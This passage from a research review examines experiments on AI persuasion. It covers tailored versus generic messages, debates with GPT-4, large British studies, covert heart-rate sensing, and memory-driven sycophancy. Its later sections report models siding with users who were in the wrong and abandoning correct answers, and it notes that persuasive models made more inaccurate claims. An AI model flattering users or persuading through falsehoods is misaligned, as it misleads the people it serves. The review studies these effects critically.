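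In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. For each pair, 120 people marked on a scale which ad they found more effective. The more extraverted someone was, the more they favoured the extravert ad. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated this with 471 people, all three effects were smaller, and the one for openness fell by more than half.

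A further study of 192 people had mixed results. Sneaker ads matched to personality worked for two of four traits. Exercise ads matched to whether people care more about making gains or avoiding losses had no clear effect. Appeals for climate action did better with people who held the moral values invoked, but only for three of the five values.

Every message in these sub-studies was meant for some particular kind of person, so they can't show whether tailoring beats a good generic message.

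Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored messages with generic ones. They built a web application that added each participant's demographic and political details to GPT-4's instructions during the survey. Across 8,587 people and four political issues, the tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.226), and changing the type or number of details GPT-4 received did not change the overall pattern.

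That *P*-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, so the true effect of tailoring could be anywhere from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of just under 1 point. These data rule out a gain as large as the 70% that Tappin and colleagues found with video ads, which would have been more than 4 points here. But their algorithm had learned from people's reactions to those ads, whereas GPT-4 had to predict from general knowledge which arguments would persuade whom.

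### Comparing a generic message, a tailored one and a conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever view each person already held, in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to what the person had said at the start of the survey
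- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change

Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, though the researchers had expected each method to work better than the one before it. The results were similar whichever side of the issue people started on.

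Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. Since the whole effect of a message is only 2.5 to 4 points, tailoring would have to increase it by roughly 40% to 60% to be reliably detected. They argue that theories of persuasion predict gains of that size, so not finding one is evidence against those theories. This is fair, but a 10% gain might still be useful to a campaign that writes to millions of voters, and the experiment would probably have missed it.

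The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise each message in one sentence to check what the tailoring had changed. The summaries overlapped heavily across the four methods, but the full texts of the generic and tailored messages differed much more clearly. GPT-4 had apparently made much the same case to everyone and adapted how it presented it. The researchers regard this as a strength because differences in the arguments didn't confuse the comparison. However, tailoring should help most when different people need different arguments, and the experiment hardly tested that.

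### What happens when the tailoring is wrong

In the earlier example, a system that misjudged too many people did worse than one that didn't tailor at all. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested whether such mistakes do harm in practice by giving some people messages meant for their opposites. Each participant saw a page of six short social media posts from six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

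GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set contained a generic post, a post tailored to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and a falsely tailored post. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, the falsely tailored post would be aimed at a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. Falsely tailored posts raised less, but the evidence for this was fairly weak. When the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for the fixed budget, the overall effect of tailoring narrowly missed statistical significance.

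In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts did raise more:

| Second experiment | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of people's posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Likes minus dislikes per view, GPT-4.5's posts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
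| Likes minus dislikes per view, people's posts | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

In this experiment, the falsely tailored messages raised almost exactly as much money as the generic ones, although Caffier and colleagues describe them as consistently underperforming. In the ratings and likes, a penalty for false tailoring appeared in both experiments, but only for GPT-4.5's posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 exaggerated its appeal to the audience it had been told to write for, which made the posts look odd to anyone else, while human writers were more restrained.

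The researchers think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because of who wrote the posts. In the first experiment, students and graduates in the behavioural sciences wrote for many kinds of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. This can only explain the results for the human-written posts, because the researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment. In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones. The second experiment is therefore weaker evidence for AI tailoring than its headline result suggests.

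The gain from tailoring was also tiny, at 2.6% of the ten-cent bonus, or about a quarter of a cent per post. Since all six charities competed for the same ten cents, tailoring a post may have shifted money away from the posts next to it without making anyone more generous. Using GPT-4.5 instead of a human writer made about as much difference, at 2.8% of the bonus.

False tailoring in these experiments was also more extreme than most real mistakes. A system that misjudges someone will usually get only one or two things wrong, whereas Caffier and colleagues reversed nearly everything. Even so, how accurate a system must be for tailoring to help depends on which result is used. Almost any accuracy would be enough based on the donations, but even perfect accuracy wouldn't help based on the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts.

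### Tests without a generic message

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by language models with ads by human experts. In the first study, with 400 people, both kinds of ad were tailored to readers high in openness or in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). Readers with the matching personality preferred the AI's ad 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. The models could tailor an ad about as well as an expert, but the result doesn't show whether tailoring made either kind of ad more effective.

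Instead of tailoring ads to personality, their second study, with 800 people, used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity. This time people preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. This doesn't show that language models are better at mass appeal than at tailoring, because the studies differed in other ways. The second also used images, and an early version of the first had already appeared in 2024, so its ads came from older models.

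A 2026 study in the journal *Scientific Reports* tested moral framing, which means presenting the same proposal in terms of different values. For example, a chatbot might recommend an insurance policy as a way to protect one's family or as a way to pay one's fair share. According to beppegrillo.it's *L'intelligenza artificiale ha imparato come convincerci*, an Italian blog post about the study, people were more likely to accept a recommendation and willing to pay more for the service when the chatbot's wording fitted their values. The effect was strongest among people with firmer political convictions. Those who read the fitting version also felt the system understood them better, which seemed to be part of why it worked.

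Since the substance of the recommendation stayed much the same, the wording probably caused the effect. But this experiment, too, compared wording that fitted the person's values with wording that fitted them less well. The blog post also doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and people often don't pay what they say they would.

### Why the results differ

#### How good the generic message was

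Hackenburg and Margetts' generic messages shifted opinion by more than 6 points, which is hard to improve on. Tailoring may even make a message worse, because text meant to appeal to one type of reader can displace a stronger argument. GPT-4.5's charity posts were about 36 words long, so a line about faith or youth took up much of the space needed to explain why the charity deserved money.

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three studies with 618 people. When the model was free to choose the content, matching messages to personality had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers suspected that the model was changing what it said about the product as well as how it said it. When they made it stick to the product's main features and vary only the style, matching worked much more reliably. This suggests that changes in content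 can obscure the effect of matching, so a failure to find an effect may sometimes reflect poor instructions to the model.

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5. Newer models may be better at tailoring, but they are probably also better at writing generic messages. Whether tailoring becomes more of an advantage depends on which of the two improves faster, and experiments on old models can't show that.

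#### What the model knew about the reader

In most of these experiments, participants described themselves in a questionnaire, so the model's information was about as accurate as it could be. A chatbot usually has to infer such things, and the research described earlier found that models are poor at inferring personality from conversation. In this respect, the experiments make tailoring look more effective than it would usually be in a chatbot.

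But the messages were also tailored using little information about each person. It is hard to infer why someone opposes immigration from their age, party and a few personality scores, whereas a chatbot's memory of a year of conversations might include the fact that their brother lost his job to a foreign contractor. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some details that are harder to obtain might make tailoring more effective. This could be true even though Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from adding more demographic and political details.

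The models also had no record of which messages had worked on similar people. These experiments therefore test a model's guesses about its readers, not the persuader Kokotajlo imagined, which learns from the results of millions of conversations.

#### Whether researchers measured ratings or choices

Asking people which of two ads is better draws their attention to the difference between them. People normally see an ad by itself and may not care about its tone. Ratings also predict behaviour poorly. In the two donation experiments, the rank correlations between how persuasive someone found a post and how much they gave were 0.34 and 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were low partly because people had only ten cents to share among six charities.

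But ratings don't always overstate tailoring's effect on behaviour. In the second donation experiment, people gave more in response to tailored posts even though they rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive.

#### The size of the sample

Detecting a gain of half a point, as in the worked example, would take about 39,000 people, even if their opinions beforehand accounted for half the variance in their opinions afterwards. Each of these experiments had less than a quarter of that number, so they can rule out large gains but can't distinguish a small gain from none.

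Statistically significant effects in small experiments also tend to be overestimates, because with 120 participants an effect has to look large to reach significance. This may be why the personality effects in Matz and Teeny's first sub-study shrank when they repeated it with more people.

#### Whether readers noticed

In the sub-study with 471 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested whether readers resist a message when they realise it is designed to exploit their personality. They told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that an AI had both written the ads and aimed them at particular personalities. Neither warning detectably weakened the effect. This agrees with Carrella and colleagues' finding that warnings don't remove the advantage of microtargeted ads. But each group had only about 157 people, so the sub-study could have missed a moderate weakening.

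Readers may mind more that a machine wrote the message. In Meguellati and colleagues' second study, people were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer the AI's ad when they correctly identified it as AI-made. But recognition was not randomly assigned, so some people may have disliked an ad first and then guessed that a machine had made it.

Tailoring is probably easiest to notice when it is badly aimed. Caffier and colleagues didn't tell participants that any posts were tailored, yet participants still rated GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts worse. A retired man can see that a post full of youthful slang isn't meant for him, even if nobody mentions tailoring, but he may think a well-aimed post is just well written.

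### What a meta-analysis can and cannot settle

Combining the results of many studies in a meta-analysis should help when each study is too small to detect a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, which provided 12 comparisons between messages from language models and from people.

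They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. The combined result was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, that is a lead of half a point for AI, and the true average could be anywhere from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. Language models and people were therefore about equally persuasive on average, although results varied a lot from study to study.

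The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues provides almost no evidence about tailoring. It included only studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, which excluded experiments that compared tailored with generic AI messages but had no human ones. Of the 12 comparisons, 11 involved no tailoring and the twelfth came from a live debate with GPT-4, so none tested a tailored one-way message. The researchers list tailoring among the questions that need more study.

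They also examined why results varied. A statistical model that included the type of AI, the topic and whether people could reply explained 82% of the variation between studies. But it estimated five differences from only 12 results, and they acknowledge that a model that flexible will often fit well by chance. Tailoring wasn't one of the factors, and including it wouldn't have been useful because only one comparison involved tailoring.

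A meta-analysis of tailoring would need to combine the *difference* between tailored and generic messages from each experiment. It would also have to account for different outcomes, since Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions on political issues, while Caffier and colleagues measured how people divided ten cents. An average across these outcomes could be precise but hard to apply to either.

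## Experiments with live conversation

Unlike someone who only reads a persuasive message, a person talking with a chatbot can say which part failed to convince her, and the chatbot can address it in its next reply. The chatbot can therefore use both what the researchers give it beforehand, such as her age and party, and what she types. Both are part of *u* in the earlier notation.

Most experiments on tailoring in conversation vary only whether the chatbot is given personal data about the person beforehand. A chatbot without that data still reads and answers everything she writes, so it also adapts to her. The comparison therefore measures only what the data adds to that adaptation, which is a narrower test than comparing a tailored message with a generic one.

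### What the best-known result shows

The most cited result on AI tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in short debates of several rounds. The experiment randomly varied three things, giving 12 combinations: whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4, whether the opponent received demographic data about the participant, and whether people tend to hold weak, medium or strong opinions on the topic.

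Two figures from this experiment became famous. With personal data, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of producing more agreement, and it was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time. These are the same result in different units. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so two equally persuasive opponents would have odds of 1 to 1. Odds 81.2% higher are 1.812 to 1, and

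1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 64.4%

The 64% figure is how often GPT-4 came out ahead, leaving out ties, so chance alone would give 50%. It doesn't measure how large the lead was, so it is wrong to shorten the result to "GPT-4 is 65% more persuasive", as people sometimes do. The margin of error is also wide, from about 56% to 72%.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because it replaces a person with GPT-4 and gives GPT-4 the data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (*P* = 0.07). The 2025 paper reported this difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04) because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2026).

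GPT-4 without the data had odds only about 22% higher than a human opponent's (1.812 divided by 1.487). So the best estimate is that most of GPT-4's advantage came from the data, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the data had no effect.

### Personal data in a much larger experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and people rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

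- They put the person's initial opinion, and her written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on successful conversations, half of which came with this information and nine further details, such as age, party and political knowledge.
- They trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, and gave it the same details. The chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies each time and sent the one with the highest prediction.

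Together, these methods added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes mostly added more:

| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
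| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the best instruction made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. Personal data added about 5% to the average effect of 9.4 points, or roughly half a point. A campaign might still want such a small gain, since adding a voter's details to a model's instructions costs almost nothing.

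The reward model is a small version of the persuader Kokotajlo imagined, because it learned from the results of 56,283 earlier conversations, about 80 per issue. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to learn broad patterns, such as that people prefer detailed replies, but hardly any fine distinctions between people.

Two of the eight strategies the researchers tested involve another kind of tailoring. In moral reframing, the model fits its argument to the listener's values. In deep canvassing, it first draws out the listener's views. Both did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. One possible reason is that listening uses up turns the model could have spent on arguments.

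None of this measures how much the chatbot gained by responding to what people typed. Conversation beat a 200-word message by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5, whereas Argyle and colleagues' smaller experiment had found no clear advantage for conversation. But a seven-turn conversation probably contains much more argument than a 200-word message. A fairer test would compare the conversation with a series of prepared messages of the same total length, which the chatbot sends regardless of what the person types.

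### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. An AI system with web search checked the claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers.

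The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation. Conversations overall averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

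The persuasion didn't seem to come from false claims. In one version of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But this raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. More likely, a model makes false claims because it has to produce many claims and runs out of true ones it knows.

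### Against expert human persuaders

Several of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, then chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

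The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and researched them for about eight paid hours. The best performers in the expert groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

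| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

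The experiments produced 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice, and none credibly exceeded the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. These results fit one reading of Altman's 2023 prediction of superhuman persuasion, at least for typed conversations with strangers.

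The AI seems to have done this without a profile of the person. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models in these three experiments to persuade by providing information, and they mention no personal data in their main account of the design. The models could still adapt to what people wrote, as the human persuaders could.

After 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6 points. This comparison can't rule out that the humans chose the wrong approach, because they picked their own and may have turned to stories when facts were already failing.

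In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised funds for that charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a non-political chat, Claude raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. Claude's 14.7-pence lead over the canvassers came partly from more people donating but mostly from larger donations.

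These were small sums of money that participants had only just received. The format also suited the AI. The canvassers' 10,000 conversations were presumably spoken, but here they had to type everything live and couldn't paste in prepared text. An experienced canvasser might do much better on a doorstep, where she can hear hesitation and people can see her face.

### Why the AI won

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore ran a version of the AI that roughly matched the debaters' message length and response time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

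Limiting the AI also cut the number of checkable claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were bad at spotting false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt lied to.

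The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as they were. The coached debaters' claims therefore seem to have been more persuasive on average than the AI's, perhaps because the debaters chose theirs better.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims may persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong whatever it contains, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that works on a particular person. The third matters most for tailoring, because a chatbot that makes 37 claims doesn't have to predict which one will convince someone if that person can find it herself. Making many claims would then be a substitute for tailoring, which might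 explain why personal data added so little.

That reason probably isn't enough by itself, and the other two probably contribute as well. Suppose only the best claim for each person counts, and the claims' effects on that person are independent and follow a bell curve. The best of 37 claims should then beat the best of 12 by about half a standard deviation. The full-speed AI beat the slowed-down one by 4.2 points, so the standard deviation would have to be more than 8 points, which is a lot given that the slowed-down AI's entire effect was under 10.

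Long, fast replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. But opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders'.

### Newer models and a dispute about facts

Two other sets of experiments address whether facts are what persuades people. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covered three elections and 12 models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts by forbidding the AI to use any, and concluded that facts help. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might make a model argue worse in general.

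Their own two experiments, with 19,145 Americans, tested seven models on the minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who sided with the chatbot, which isn't comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale. On immigration, chatbots raised this share by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted no more than a minute, so the chatbots also had much more time. Even if a conversation is more persuasive than a short video, it may be less useful to a campaign if far fewer people are willing to have it.

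Unlike in the 2025 British experiments, telling models to use facts made no difference on average. It helped some models and hurt others, as the second experiment shows:

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5's drop appeared on both issues and on both sides of each, so it is unlikely to be chance. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 asked people about their own situation, proposed compromises and sometimes suggested an action, such as calling a representative. When told to use information, it did these things less often and cited many more sources.

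Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies to see which were associated with persuasion. A rating one point higher for calls to action was associated with an extra shift of 0.38 points on a five-point agreement scale. The association was close to zero for sources and numbers, and higher ratings for rebutting the user were associated with a smaller shift. Tailoring replies to what the user had said and asking about the user's situation were each associated with an extra shift of about 0.08 points.

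These associations don't show what caused what. For example, a model may suggest calling a representative only when the user already sounds convinced. The figure for tailored replies could easily be too low, because all the models tailored their replies. Average ratings for tailoring ranged only from 3.6 to 4.2 across the eight combinations of model and instruction, which left little variation to analyze.

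The plain instruction told models what position to argue but not how to argue it, and they still responded to each user's particular claims. Current models evidently tailor their arguments without being told to, at least when their goal is to persuade. But these models had little information about each user, since the median participant typed just 68 words.

### Adapting to signals people don't mean to send

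A chatbot could learn more about a person from measurements of her body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured pupil size. Each person held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion she had chosen. In two of them, the software gave GPT-4 Turbo figures on how much her heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, with instructions to infer her state and adjust its tone without mentioning that it was doing so. One of these two conversations took place before she knew about the sensing and the other after.

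Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot that used it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards that position with sensing, also on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

If that estimate is right, the gain is much larger than the one personal data produced in the British experiments. But an estimate from 24 people is very rough, and they often discussed different topics with and without sensing. The chatbot with sensing also had extra instructions. An earlier check did show that the data affected what the model wrote. Judges found replies adapted to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and an instruction to use it, but in only 15.1% when it had the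 instruction alone.

This result doesn't show that the model correctly inferred anyone's feelings. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might be more persuasive to anyone. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model another participant's heart rate and pupil data. If the model was no more persuasive with a participant's own data than with someone else's, the gain would come from the change of style.

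After people learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but how far it moved their opinions didn't clearly change. The researchers always told them halfway through the session, so tiredness or boredom might explain the lower ratings. One participant said they knew about the signals but couldn't tell how the chatbot was using them.

### How long the effects last

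Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions immediately after the conversation. The 2025 British experiments also included a follow-up a month later for people who had talked to GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The experiments with expert persuaders had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

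About 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, but almost none would have if it had kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month. This suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts, though the comparison is rough because the models, issues and participants differed between the two follow-ups. The lasting part makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

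These figures describe whole conversations and don't show whether tailoring makes an effect last longer. It might, if people remember an argument more easily when it connects to their own lives.

### What a longer acquaintance might change

In all these experiments, the chatbot had no history with the participant. Even the longest conversations typically took about a quarter of an hour, and most personal data came from a short questionnaire. Barnes worried mainly about companions and assistants that talk with a person for months. These experiments hardly test that worry, so the small effects they found from personal data are weak evidence against it.

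Over a longer acquaintance, the effects of separate conversations might build up. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added together, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. That estimate is probably far too high, because the tenth conversation would repeat many of the arguments from the first. But it could be too low if the system noticed which arguments the person had accepted and built on them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

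The system would also have far more information, including about how to persuade her. Her past conversations might show, for instance, that she changes her mind only after a night's sleep. No experiment here gave a model that kind of information.

She might also come to trust the system for reasons unrelated to its arguments, as with the reliable assistant Barnes described. Text messages from friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers in persuasion may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. An assistant that someone has used for long enough could benefit from the same trust.

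An experiment could separate the effect of an assistant's knowledge about a user from the effect of the user's trust in it. After people had used an assistant for several months, researchers could have each person hear the same policy defended by one of three chatbots: the familiar assistant with its memory, the familiar assistant with its memory switched off, or an unfamiliar one given the full record of their conversations. If the unfamiliar chatbot persuaded people as well as the familiar one with its memory, the influence would come from knowledge, and anyone who obtained the record could use it. If the familiar assistant did just as well without its memory, its influence would come from trust, and deleting what it knew about a user wouldn't reduce it.

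## What deployed systems show

In the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers usually picked the issues, told the model what to argue and paid people to take part. In ordinary use, people choose the topic themselves and usually nobody has told the model to change their minds, so the results may not carry over. Other researchers have examined how chatbots respond to people with real or simulated histories, and whether tailored messages work on people who never signed up for a study.

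### Same question, different user

Auditors test for unequal treatment by asking a chatbot the same question (*q*) many times and changing only the information it has about the user (*u*). Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this by changing only the apparent owner of a Claude Code account. They found small differences on average and larger ones for a few famous people.

Some differences are harmless, as when a nurse and a patient get the same facts in different wording. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' long-term memory, counts a reply as a failure if the question calls for a neutral, factual answer but the reply is slanted towards stored beliefs or traits of the user. Answers to questions of judgement, such as whether the user behaved badly in an argument, are harder to classify, and memory seems to affect them most.

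Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges each asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" They had adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

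The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
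| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A memory profile would therefore raise the share of replies in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sides completely with the user from 30% to roughly 75%. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

A memory profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises, but it had a much larger effect on three of the models. The researchers had supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If so, a provider could make its chatbot more or less sycophantic just by rewording the instructions that accompany memory.

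Some of the increase was unrelated to the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated artificial conversations, Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 points more so. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, didn't change significantly with either kind of user history, so a model can have a memory without becoming more sycophantic.

These results compare users who have a history with users who don't. The researchers also checked whether a history had more effect for some kinds of people than for others, and found no significant difference by gender or politics. With only 38 students, they could have missed small or moderate differences.

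The students' politics did matter in a second test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible US government policies on issues such as taxes and abortion. Students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale, without knowing whether the model had seen their history. On average, the history made no clear difference. But when the model could correctly infer a student's politics, its explanations were about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views than when it couldn't. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately by their own ratings, and Claude did so for 45%.

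This is evidence, although from a small sample, that models can tailor their explanations without being told to. The explanations didn't have to contain anything false, since a model could accurately describe one tax policy to a left-leaning student and a different one to a right-leaning student.

### Facts hold up better than moral judgements

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested newer models on questions with agreed answers. They had language models write conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. In 398 conversations, the misconception is about science or medicine. In the other 200, it is a moral principle that would lead someone to approve of the wrong action in an everyday dilemma.

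A model then answered the related question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with notes on the conversation from one of three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot. The researchers took the questions that the model got right with no history and counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
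|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Memory barely affected GPT-5.2's answers on science but often reversed its moral judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of the moral dilemmas when it had the whole conversation and on 40.2% when it had Mem0's notes.

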